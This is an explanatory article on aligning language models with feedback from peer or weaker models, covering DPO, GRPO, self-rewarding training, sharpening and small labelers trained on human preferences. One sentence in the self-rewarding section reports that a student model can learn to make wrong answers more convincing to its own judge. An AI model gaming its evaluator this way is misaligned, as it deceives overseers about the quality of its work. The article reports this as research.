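# Aligning a model with feedback from models no stronger than itself

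## What it means to train a model on feedback from an equal or weaker one

Training on AI feedback is a way to shape the behavior of a large language model, the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Its developers then train it on judgments of its answers, so that better answers become more likely. People used to supply nearly all of those judgments, but with AI feedback another model supplies them. The model being trained is called the student, or the policy, and the model whose outputs become the training signal is called the labeler. A labeler that scores an answer or compares two answers is called a judge.

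Often the labeler is much stronger than the student, and the method works because the student gains some of the labeler's ability. It isn't obvious what a student could learn from itself, a peer of about the same ability, or a weaker model, because such a labeler probably gets many of the same things wrong.

The puzzle is most pressing for whoever trains the strongest model, because they have no stronger model to get feedback from. Human feedback also becomes harder to rely on. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that human review costs more as models' chains of reasoning grow longer, and that on tasks near the limit of expert ability, reviewers may need a model's help to find the errors.

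Projects that release their models openly have another reason to care about feedback from equal or weaker models, because training on a proprietary model's outputs would make them depend on its owner's permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract over 16 million exchanges from Claude, in violation of Anthropic's terms of service. Doing without such outputs can slow progress, which ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, reportedly accepted when it barred its researchers from training on rivals' models in 2023 (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

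### One training example, start to finish

Given the prompt "Which planet in the Solar System has the shortest day?", the student might answer "Jupiter, which turns once in about ten hours" the first time and "Mercury, because it is closest to the Sun" the second. Its answers can differ because it draws each word at random according to its own probabilities. The labeler receives the prompt with both answers and marks one as better. The two answers and the mark make a preference pair. An update to the student's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, then makes the marked answer slightly more probable and the other slightly less. Training repeats this over many thousands of prompts.

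The training update doesn't check whether a label is correct. If the question is which planet has the shortest day, the correct answer is Jupiter. But a labeler that confuses the shortest day with the shortest year will mark Mercury as correct, and the same update will make the student more likely to answer Mercury.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced a form of AI feedback in which a language model reads two responses alongside a written principle, such as a request to pick the less harmful one, and the probabilities it gives to options A and B become the label. Human annotators still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

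### How a label changes the student

Before training on feedback, the student normally goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training on prompts paired with good answers. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) stresses that SFT uses the same objective as the original training on raw text. Both raise the probability of each next word in the example, but SFT uses a much smaller and better collection of examples. A labeler can already play a part at this stage. The student writes several answers, the labeler picks the best, and the student fine-tunes on that one. The rejected answers are discarded, so the student never learns what was wrong with them.

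Preference pairs keep that information. One way to use them is to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption is that the probability of a labeler preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

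Two answers with equal rewards each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then trains the student to produce answers that score highly. A penalty keeps the student close to its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on.

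Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the student's own probabilities can stand in for the reward, which leaves one loss to minimize:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the student's probability of giving answer $y$ to this prompt, and $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the student from before training, so $h(y)$ is positive when training has made the answer more probable. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the student close to that copy. At the first step the student and the copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the Jupiter answer and halves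 that of the Mercury answer, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to about 0.626.

The size of each update also varies. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, a pair counts for more when the student has moved toward the rejected answer relative to the frozen copy. This concentrates training on the student's mistakes if the labeler is reliable. But when the labeler is unreliable, a false label that contradicts what the student has learned from other pairs has a larger effect on the update than a label that agrees with it.

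Group-relative reinforcement learning works with more than two answers at a time. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the best-known version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The student writes a group of answers to one prompt, each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and the method compares that reward with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

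The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes an answer more or less probable. Suppose the student writes eight answers about the shortest day, and the labeler gives 1 to three of them and 0 to the other five. The three get an advantage of about +1.29 and the five about −0.77. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero, and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, the student learns nothing from the rewards on that prompt. So under this method, a labeler that accepts every answer neither helps the student nor does direct damage, while one that rewards worse answers more than better ones does damage.

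### What "no stronger" can mean

Labelers can differ in at least four ways: how many parameters they have, how often they solve the task themselves, how often they judge other answers correctly, and how much training on human labels they have had. Papers don't separate these properties when they call a labeler "weak," "small," or "the same model."

A labeler can easily be weaker than the student by one measure and stronger by another. Suppose a student with 70 billion parameters answers 70 of 100 astronomy questions correctly, and a labeler with 2 billion answers 45. Both are then shown 100 pairs of answers, each with one right and one wrong. The labeler picks the right one 80 times and the student 72 times, because the labeler has trained on a large set of comparisons marked by people. The labeler is smaller than the student and worse at answering the questions, but it is better at judging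 answers and has had more human supervision.

Real models show much the same pattern. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model with only 1.7 billion parameters that averages 75.2 across seven judging benchmarks. A reward model with 70 billion parameters averages 73.8, and GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose flagship of 2024, averages 70.4. The small model beats GPT-4o on six of the benchmarks and is level with it on the seventh, which tests agreement with human preferences, but the 70-billion-parameter model beats the small one on two. Solving accuracy doesn't apply to the small model because a reward model writes no answers. Its advantage comes from 26 million preference pairs, which language models curated by following the example of human annotators. Those annotators had to look facts up in a search engine and have code run before deciding. A student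 trained on the small model's labels therefore learns indirectly from those people, so it would be misleading to cite the result as evidence of what a small model can teach unaided.

A judge's measured accuracy also depends on which answers it is tested on. Benchmarks count how often the judge agrees with a known ranking of answers. Reward models score about 20 points lower on average on the harder *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) than on the original RewardBench.

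How far can solving and judging really separate? Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, give a reason to expect them to stay close. A judge without a reference answer, on their account, in effect solves the question for itself and approves whatever matches its own solution. Let the question have $k$ possible answers, let the judge solve it with probability $c$, and let its wrong solutions spread evenly over the wrong options. It then approves a correct answer with probability $c$ and a wrong one with probability $(1-c)/(k-1)$. The chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting half, is

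$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + c - \frac{1-c}{k-1}\right)$$

With four options and $c = 0.7$, this comes to 0.8. With $c = 0.25$, the accuracy of random guessing, it comes to 0.5 and the labels carry no information. Chen and colleagues treat the formula as an upper bound, because a judge that tends to pick the same wrong option as the student will approve wrong answers more often than the formula assumes. They also restrict it to questions with a single answer and no rubric or outside evidence. A judge that can check the units of a result, or one step of a supplied proof, may catch an error in a problem it could not have solved.

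The measurements suggest that a model's ability to judge solutions is only loosely tied to its ability to produce them. *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025), which tests inference from clinical statements, reports that models solving fewer than half the items often judged more than 70% of solutions correctly. This comparison makes the judging look better than it is, because a judge that rejects every solution scores 70% when the solver is wrong on 70% of items. Judging accuracy also varied by question type, from 98–100% on causal attribution to 20–60% on items that required combining several facts.

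Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 21 models as both solvers and judges on nine benchmarks and found that more accurate solvers also tend to be more accurate judges. But the better solvers gained no more than the others from filtering their own answers, and they were more prone to accept wrong answers from themselves or related models. A result about an equal or weaker labeler therefore means little unless we know which property was equal or weaker. For judging, the relevant property is the labeler's accuracy on the answers of the student being trained, since accuracy can depend on whose answers are being judged.

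### Who labels whom

In self-labeling, the student produces its own training signal. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (2026), for example, the model answers a problem several times, treats the most common final answer as the official solution, and trains on the problems where its attempts disagreed. The label comes from the student's own parameters, but it can be based on different information. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the general scheme, in which one model plays both teacher and student and only the prompt differs. The teacher's prompt might include a worked solution, and if a person wrote it, the student is learning from a person even though the method is called self-distillation.

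A peer is a labeler about as capable as the student. It can be a separate copy of the student, another model from the same family, or a model from a different developer that scores about the same. These peers differ in how much training data and design they share with the student, and so in how likely they are to share its mistakes.

A labeler that is weaker than the student at a task may give feedback that is easier to produce than a verdict. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model critiques each of a stronger model's answers, without having to solve the problem, state a preference or say whether the answer is right. The strong model reads the critique and is then trained to behave the same way without it. The critique only has to be useful and not misleading, which is much easier for a weak model to achieve than a correct solution.

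Training a model on feedback from an equal or weaker one differs from distillation, which Anthropic defines as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. Laboratories routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own systems. In its classic form, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each word. A strong judge that only marks which of two answers is better gives the student much less information per example, but it still passes along knowledge the student lacks.

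Much of the apparent success of AI feedback may come from using a critic much stronger than the model being trained. Patel describes a 2024 evaluation by Sharma and colleagues, who suspected that this explained many reported gains. They found that plain supervised fine-tuning, with the stronger model as teacher, could outperform the full procedure of preference labels and reinforcement learning. A labeler no stronger than the student has no extra ability to pass on, so a gain from its feedback needs a different explanation.

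## Where a useful signal can come from when the labeler is no better than the student

Suppose a student and a labeler answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Each gets 30 wrong, including 15 that both get wrong. If the student copies all of the labeler's answers, it corrects 15 errors and adds 15 new ones, so its accuracy stays at 70%.

The student could instead train only on the questions where it and the labeler agree. Both are right on 55 questions and both are wrong on 15, so 55 of the 70 answers they agree on (about 79%) are correct. Using the labeler to select answers therefore produces better training data than copying the labeler's answers.

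How much better depends on how far the errors overlap. If both models have error rate $e$ and are both wrong on a fraction $b$ of the questions, the accuracy of the answers they agree on is

$$\frac{1-2e+b}{1-2e+2b}$$

With 30 errors each, this gives:

| Questions both get wrong | Questions they agree on | Accuracy where they agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | 100% |
| 9 (independent errors) | 58 | 84% |
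| 15 | 70 | 79% |
| 30 (identical errors) | 100 | 70% |

Better data doesn't guarantee a better student. The student already gave those 70 answers, and on the other 30 questions each model is right half the time, so their disagreement doesn't show which one to believe. Training on the 70 answers helps only if what the student learns from them improves its answers to other questions. Selection works more directly when the student writes several answers to each question, because training can then shift probability from the answers the labeler rejects to the ones it accepts.

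### Judging can be easier than answering

The usual explanation for how a model could improve on its own judgments is that recognizing a correct answer is easier than producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a quantity they could measure. Let $J(f)$ be the average accuracy of the answers that student $f$ writes. A judge $g$ gives each answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $\hat u_g(x,y)$, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight, for example 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. Reweighting the student's answers gives a new distribution:

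$$f_w(y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\, w\big(\hat u_g(x,y)\big)$$

The generation–verification gap is the accuracy that this adds:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_w) - J(f)$$

Suppose a student answers a question correctly in 70% of its attempts, and a judge accepts 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Of all attempts, 56% are correct and accepted, and 12% are wrong and accepted. The accepted answers are therefore about 82% correct, a gap of 12 points over the student's 70%. The judge makes many mistakes, but the gap is positive as long as it accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. If it accepted both equally often, the gap would be zero.

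A student that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each prompt by the distance to a perfect score. The relative gap is about 41% in the example. For the student to improve, its answers must also vary in quality, and training must reproduce the reweighted distribution. If the trained student's accuracy is at most $\varepsilon$ below that distribution's, the student gains at least the absolute gap minus $\varepsilon$.

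Song and colleagues measured the gap by sampling 128 answers per question from models of several families and having a model score each answer once. On math problems, medium and large models could usually improve on their own answers, while the smallest gained little or nothing with most ways of judging. When one model judged another's answers, the gap grew with the judge's capability and shrank with the student's, because a better student's errors are harder to detect. A smaller judge didn't reliably help a larger student.

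A sudoku experiment shows that a task can be easy to check in principle but still hard for a given model to check. Qwen-2 72B, an open model from Alibaba, solved 8.8% of four-by-four puzzles and gained 17 points by filtering its own answers. Versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained almost nothing, apparently because they couldn't check a completed grid, even though checking one takes much less work than filling it in.

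On trivia questions the gap was below one point at every size. Song and colleagues expected this, because a model that never learned a fact can't use it to judge answers either. But Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that a model can recognize a fact it can't recall. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could confirm a fact before they could produce it, and later training on unrelated facts damaged recall more than recognition. With real facts, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash recognized some old basketball scores that they couldn't recall.

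These results are compatible because a model that can recognize the right answer may never write it, leaving no right answer to select among its own outputs. The gap between recognizing and producing correct facts should therefore be most useful when another model writes the candidate answers. However, when Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version, the models switched to the new answer but still accepted the old one. A judge in that state would approve outdated answers.

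Judging also tends to be worst where the student most needs it. In an experiment from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model compared two repairs of a faulty response, one written with user feedback and one without. It chose the repair that used feedback 87.7% of the time on queries where it could fix the response without feedback, but only 72.2% of the time on queries where it needed the feedback.

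### Sharpening what the student already knows

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a student can learn from judging itself, even though no new information enters, because a model can contain knowledge that its ordinary way of answering doesn't bring out. It writes one word at a time, and a likely beginning doesn't always lead to the most likely complete answer.

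Suppose a student starts an algebra solution with a substitution 60% of the time and with factoring 40% of the time. After substituting, it continues in many different ways, none more than 30% of the time. After factoring, it continues the same way 90% of the time. The most likely complete solution that starts with a substitution therefore has a probability of at most 18%, while the most likely one that starts with factoring has a probability of 36%. A student that always takes the most likely next step starts with the substitution and misses the more likely solution. Computing the probability of a finished answer is easy, but finding the most likely answer can be intractable.

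Huang and colleagues use the term sharpening for training that moves a model toward the answers it rates most highly itself. In the simplest version, the rating is the logarithm of the answer's probability under the starting model $\pi_0$. The student can write many answers, keep the most probable one and fine-tune on it. It can also use reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from $\pi_0$, in which case the ideal result is

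$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, this squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to one. If a question has three possible answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the leading answer rises to 66% and the second falls to 24%. This helps the student if the leading answer is correct but makes it worse if the second is.

Sharpening therefore works only if the model tends to be more confident in correct answers, which is the case on many tasks. Across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat picking the most likely word at each step. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers kept much of the benefit without having to sample 50 answers each time. Majority voting also depends on the student's most common answers being right more often than its other answers.

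More rounds of training don't remove this dependence. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a student that repeatedly trains on its own probabilities. The paper measures the student's initial uncertainty by averaging $1/\pi_0(y^* \mid x)$ over prompts, where $y^*$ is the student's most probable answer. If that answer has a probability of one in a thousand on every prompt, the measure is 1,000. The paper proves that a single round can fail when the measure is about as large as the number of training examples, and that repeated rounds make the effect of a poor start fade exponentially. However, the student's most probable answer may be false. A student that wrongly favors Mercury as the planet with the shortest day would satisfy the guarantee by answering Mercury every time.

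### Models that reward themselves

A self-rewarding model writes answers, scores them and trains on the scores. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues built one from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 model-written judgments, chosen because they ranked answers the way human annotators had.

For each new prompt, the model wrote four answers and scored each one three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair for DPO. The updated model then repeated the process, judging its own answers. When GPT-4 compared the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, it chose the model's 9.9% of the time before the self-rewarding rounds, 15.4% after the first and 20.4% after the second. The model's agreement with human rankings also improved.

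The model's mathematics and logical reasoning didn't improve, so Yuan and colleagues infer that the training mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows, as sharpening would predict. The model also had more outside help than its name suggests. Human rankings shaped its judging, a separate chat model wrote the new prompts, and Anthropic's Claude 2 compared successive versions to decide when to stop training.

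Later work found that the gains soon stop. In Song and colleagues' experiments with repeated self-training on math, the generation–verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The students also became less likely to find a correct answer given many attempts. Song and colleagues suspect that the judge fails to recognize some rare correct answers, so training removes them.

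A student that improves past a fixed judge stops getting useful feedback, so one response is to train the judge as well. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also evaluates its own judgments and learns from those evaluations. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of a mathematical solution. In both methods, the student and the judge still share parameters, so the same error can affect both an answer and its evaluation. The student may even learn to make wrong answers more convincing to its judge, as *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) demonstrates.

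### A peer with different knowledge

A separate model can correctly answer questions the student gets wrong, even if both have the same overall score. Suppose a test has 50 chemistry questions and 50 astronomy questions. The student gets 45 of the chemistry questions and 25 of the astronomy questions right, and the labeler does the reverse, so both score 70%. If the student copies the labeler on astronomy only, it can reach 90%. This requires knowing which model is better at each subject, or being able to tell from their answers.

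Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, looked for such differences among three small models from different developers: Gemma-2-2B, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each model wrote several answers to math problems, and all three then acted as judges, each choosing the answer it gave the highest probability. In most cases, a model's accuracy improved most when one of the other two was the judge.

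Their training method has the models answer each question in turn, with every model seeing the earlier answers. The last answer, $y_N$, serves as a reference. For each earlier model $i$, the method computes how much the model's own answer $y_i$ raises the probability it gives to the reference:

$$r_i = \log p_i(y_N \mid x, y_i) - \log p_i(y_N \mid x)$$

The model then fine-tunes on its own answer with weight $\sigma(-r_i/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a constant, so an answer that is less helpful for predicting the reference gets a larger weight. The order of the models changes between passes through the data.

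After five passes, average accuracy rose by 3.0 points on simultaneous equations, 2.2 on harder math problems and 4.3 on arithmetic word problems. The gap between each model and its best judge shrank by 26–40%. The improvement was uneven. On the arithmetic problems, Qwen's accuracy rose from 85.8% to 90.2%, while Gemma's rose from 56.6% to 57.5%, less than the variation between its runs.

Qwen was the most accurate of the three models on every test and still improved on all of them, so the gains don't seem to come only from a strong model teaching weaker ones. Copying the group's most common answer doesn't explain the gains either. Fine-tuning Qwen on majority answers lowered its accuracy on the equations from 21.4% to 20.2%, whereas the peer method raised it to 25.5%.

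It is less clear why the method works. Feng and colleagues say the larger updates correct models that disagree with the group. But fine-tuning on an answer makes that answer more likely, so the rule gives the most weight to answers that fit the group least. These answers may still be useful because half of them come from a model that has already read another model's attempt. The models also trained on the test questions, though without the correct answers, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain would carry over to new questions.

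### Information from outside the student

A labeler can also help when it has information or tools the student lacked, such as a worked solution, a calculator or a source document. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) uses the fact that mistakes are easier to find with a correct solution at hand. The method uses two copies of Qwen3-8B. One writes feedback based on a problem, an attempt and the reference solution. The other learns to give the same feedback from only the problem and the attempt, and is also rewarded for correct verdicts.

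The trained judge then comments on a student's attempts over up to 20 rounds of revision. On problems that the student had solved at least once but in fewer than 20% of its tries, the final solve rate was 27.4% with the trained judge, compared with 20.6% with an untrained judge of the same size. The difference was much larger on the hardest science questions, where the student started at 1.5% and reached 21.0% with the trained judge, compared with 2.1% with the untrained one. The untrained judge's scores kept rising from round to round while accuracy did not change.

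When Wu and Raghunathan told the student whether each attempt was actually correct, adding the untrained judge's comments still raised accuracy by 5.2 points over the verdict alone. The trained judge's comments added another 3.2 points. A model can therefore give useful advice about an error it wouldn't reliably have detected.

They also trained the student inside the revision loop and compared its own feedback with the trained judge's:

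| Student | First attempt | After 20 rounds of revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training in the loop | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Trained with its own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Trained with the trained judge's feedback | 31.2% | 43.3% |

On the first attempt, self-feedback does nearly as well as feedback from the better judge. But in both cases the reward came from comparing the final answer with the known correct one. The student's feedback helped it find solutions, while the known answers determined which solutions training reinforced, so this result isn't evidence that a model can supply its own reward.

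Outside evidence can also come from a task's source files. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each produce ten versions of reports, spreadsheets and other office work, then check their own claims against those files. In one set of tasks, 34% of the values that all ten of Claude's versions agreed on were wrong. Where the versions disagreed, at least one was correct 74% of the time, but the most common value was correct only 47% of the time. Checking the files and revising the work raised average scores by 6.2 points for Gemini and 6.4 for Claude.

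Given the same files and tools but no checking procedure, the models achieved only about half of the improvement from choosing the best version. The full system included a library of checks that people had written, such as making sure that a growth rate covers the years in its label. Zhang and colleagues didn't train the models on the results, so their experiment shows that a model can obtain better labels for its own work, but not how much it would learn from them. Yang and colleagues describe a training method, SPELL, that uses outside evidence to keep the judge accurate, by testing its updates on questions whose answers a simple rule can check.

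### Is a stronger model responsible for the gains?

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tested a labeler the same size as the student. The student was the extra-small version of Google's PaLM 2, fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts. The labeler compared each pair of summaries in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two results because small models often favor an answer for its position. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to train the student.

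When the student and the labeler were both the extra-small version of PaLM 2, human evaluators preferred the trained student's summaries to the fine-tuned baseline's 68% of the time. With the large version as labeler, the figure was 71%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07). The closeness of these results is surprising, because the extra-small labeler agreed with human preferences on only 62.7% of pairs and the large one on 78.0%. A plausible explanation is that a reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, so the labeler's errors partly cancel unless they all favor the same thing, such as longer summaries.

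The small labeler had general instruction training while the student had trained on summaries, so the two weren't identical. Lee and colleagues ran a stricter test on helpful dialogue, using the same model as the labeler and the starting student. The labeler rated each response from 1 to 10, and the rating served directly as the reward. Evaluators preferred the trained student to the baseline 66% of the time.

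Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, suspected that many other reported gains came from using a labeler stronger than the model that wrote the fine-tuning data. In popular datasets, GPT-3.5 wrote the answers and GPT-4 gave the feedback, so a gain from feedback might only make up for mediocre fine-tuning data.

To test this, they fine-tuned several open models on 10% of a set of prompts and used the remaining 90% for feedback training with DPO. When GPT-3.5 wrote the fine-tuning answers and GPT-4 gave the feedback, the feedback raised the win rate by more than 10 points for most models. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, without feedback, did as well or better. When GPT-4 both wrote the answers and gave the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. Using Claude in place of GPT-4 gave similar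 results.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible cause with a toy problem that has 100 actions. The stronger model's choices rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Feedback on the student's choices improves them, but the student rarely tries actions as good as the stronger model's, so copying the stronger model works better. They add that feedback could still help if the student's answers included enough good ones and the labels were accurate.

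Their experiments didn't include an equal labeler, since GPT-4 and Claude were much stronger than any of the students. But they suggest testing one by comparing feedback training with fine-tuning on the labeler's own answers. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers is hard to beat, but fine-tuning a student on its own answers should add almost nothing, because it already gives those answers. The 66% result in Lee and colleagues' dialogue experiment can't come from a stronger labeler. However, it measures what evaluators like, so it is little evidence of whether a model can correct its own factual errors.

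Sharma and colleagues' explanation may still apply to the summaries in a weaker form. The student had learned from summaries written by Reddit users, and after it was trained with the large labeler, evaluators preferred its summaries to theirs 79% of the time. The fine-tuning data left plenty of room for improvement, and even a small labeler could recognize some of the improvements. A labeler equal to the student would probably add much less if the student had already learned from excellent examples.

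## Preferences supplied by weaker models

Weaker models can supply preferences in two ways. A small model can label pairs of answers, usually after training on some human labels. Or two weak models can each write an answer, and the student learns to prefer the better model's answers without anyone judging them.

### A small labeler trained on human preferences

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used a labeler with 125 million parameters to train students with up to 13 billion. They started from about 100,000 pairs of responses in which crowd workers had marked the more helpful or harmless one, and proceeded in four steps:

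1. They split the pairs into two parts, keeping the human labels in the first part and hiding them in the second.
2. They fine-tuned the small model, OPT-125M, on the preferred responses in the first part, then trained it on the same pairs with DPO.
3. The small model labeled the second part.
4. They fine-tuned the student on the responses that the small model preferred, then trained it with DPO on the newly labeled pairs.

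In the third step, the labels come from the small model's probabilities rather than from a written verdict. Each response's score is $h(y)$ from the DPO loss, which is how much DPO changed the response's log-probability. If DPO doubled the probability of one response and raised that of the other by only 20%, the first is labeled as better, even if the second is still more probable.

For comparison, Tao and Li trained each student on the same pairs with the original human labels. A separate reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the students' answers to new prompts. A student with 1.3 billion parameters scored 4.84 with the small model's labels and 4.63 with human labels, up from about 2.2 before fine-tuning. Mistral-7B, a newer open model, scored 7.90 with the small model's labels and 7.19 with human labels. Students of up to 13 billion parameters from the labeler's own family also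 did about as well or better with the small model's labels. GPT-4 compared the two versions of five students on 100 prompts and chose each version about half the time.

The labeler's size hardly mattered for the student with 1.3 billion parameters, which reached nearly the same result with trained labelers of 125 million, 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 did worse as a labeler than the smallest of these, but it worked from a written prompt and had to guess these annotators' preferences, which the trained labelers had learned.

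### Weighting each label by the labeler's confidence

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, changed two parts of Tao and Li's method. First, they replaced the small model's output layer with one that gives a single score, and trained the model as a reward model. Agreement with human labels rose from 54.9% to 64.8%, averaged over two small models and three dialogue datasets, and training took about half as long.

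Second, they gave each pair a weight in the student's loss according to the labeler's confidence. If $s^+$ is the score of the response the labeler prefers and $s^-$ the score of the other, the weight is

$$C = 2\big(\sigma(s^+ - s^-) - 0.5\big)$$

A score difference of 2 gives $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$ and a weight of 0.76. A difference of 0.2 gives $\sigma(0.2) \approx 0.55$ and a weight of 0.10, so the first pair counts almost eight times as much as the second. A pair with equal scores has a weight of 0.

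In a reward model, $\sigma(s^+ - s^-)$ is the predicted probability that a human annotator would prefer the response it scored higher. If that prediction is accurate, a score difference of 2 means that the label pushes the student in the direction people want 88% of the time and in the opposite direction 12% of the time. The net push is 76%, which is the weight the formula gives. This reasoning fails if the labeler is confident for bad reasons, since the pairs it gets wrong would then count the most.

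Afzali and colleagues used a reward model to compare the student's answers after preference training with its answers after fine-tuning alone. A win rate of 50% would mean that preference training made no difference. They first kept only the 30% of labels with the highest confidence. A student with 7 billion parameters trained on these labels won 66.9% of the time on average, compared with 60.8% using all the small model's labels and 60.4% using human labels.

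The weighted method keeps every pair. In the main test, the labeler trained on 30% of the human labels and the student trained on the labeler's weighted labels for the other 70%. A competing student trained on human labels for all the pairs. Averages over four sets of data were:

| Student | All human labels | 30% human labels, then the small labeler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-1.3B | 66.4% | 68.8% |
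| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1% | 70.6% |

The advantage wasn't uniform. For OPT-1.3B, the full set of human labels did better on the combined helpful and harmless dialogues, by 71.9% to 69.9%. With only 20% of the human labels, the small labeler did better, by 70.3% to 69.7%. That result came from a single run, and similar results mostly had standard deviations of 1 to 5 points between parts of the test set, so it is better to call it a tie. Equal performance would still mean four-fifths less labeling work.

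### Is the small labeler really a weak teacher?

The small model is a poor writer, but it has been trained directly on human choices between responses. In further experiments by Afzali and colleagues, increasing the labeler's size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised its agreement with human labels only from 62.5% to 65.7%. Changing the human labels had a clearer effect on the student. When 80% of the labels concerned helpfulness and 20% harmlessness, the student scored 3.5 points higher on helpfulness and 4.4 points lower on harmlessness than with an even mix. When the researchers deliberately marked some harmful responses as preferred, the student became more harmful. The small labeler is therefore better understood as a cheap way to extend human judgments to new pairs of responses than as an independent source of judgment.

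A weak model's feedback can compete with that of the people whose labels trained it, partly because human labels are noisy. In one example from the dialogue data, a user asks which vegetables have the most health benefits. Annotators preferred a response that only asked whether the user meant nutrients, while Tao and Li's small model preferred one that recommended kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage. Afzali and colleagues show another pair in which both responses are "You're welcome," so neither is better.

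Tao and Li's labeler agreed with the annotators on 60.6% of pairs, and many of the disagreements were over close calls. The scoring model favored the labeler's choice on 44.3% of the disputed pairs. GPT-4 was also less consistent on these pairs. When it judged each pair ten times, its more frequent choice made up an average of 66% of its verdicts on disputed pairs and 84% on the rest. Leaving out all the disputed pairs lowered the student's score only slightly, from 4.84 to 4.78.

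These numbers don't show that the small model's labels are better than human ones. By the same scoring model, the responses that people preferred scored an average of 1.52 points higher than those they rejected, while the gap for the small model's preferences was only 1.23. The student's apparent advantage is also uncertain, because it is small compared with the variation between random splits of the data. Over five splits, the average scores were 4.81 with the small model's labels and 4.67 with human labels, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14.

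The method of scoring is a bigger problem. When Afzali and colleagues reproduced Tao and Li's labeler, it agreed with human labels on the combined dialogues only 52.1% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Yet the 13-billion-parameter student did about as well with these labels (56.7%) as with human ones (56.9%). If nearly random labels and human labels give nearly the same result, the test may not be sensitive enough to show which labels are better.

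A reward model can also favor qualities that people wouldn't want. One output that Afzali and colleagues present as an improvement is a summary of a Reddit post that is about as long as the post. The student's fine-tuned version had written a summary about a third shorter. GPT-4's comparisons also favored confidence weighting, but GPT-4 is a model too, and its preferences can also differ from people's. Neither study had people compare the final students' answers.

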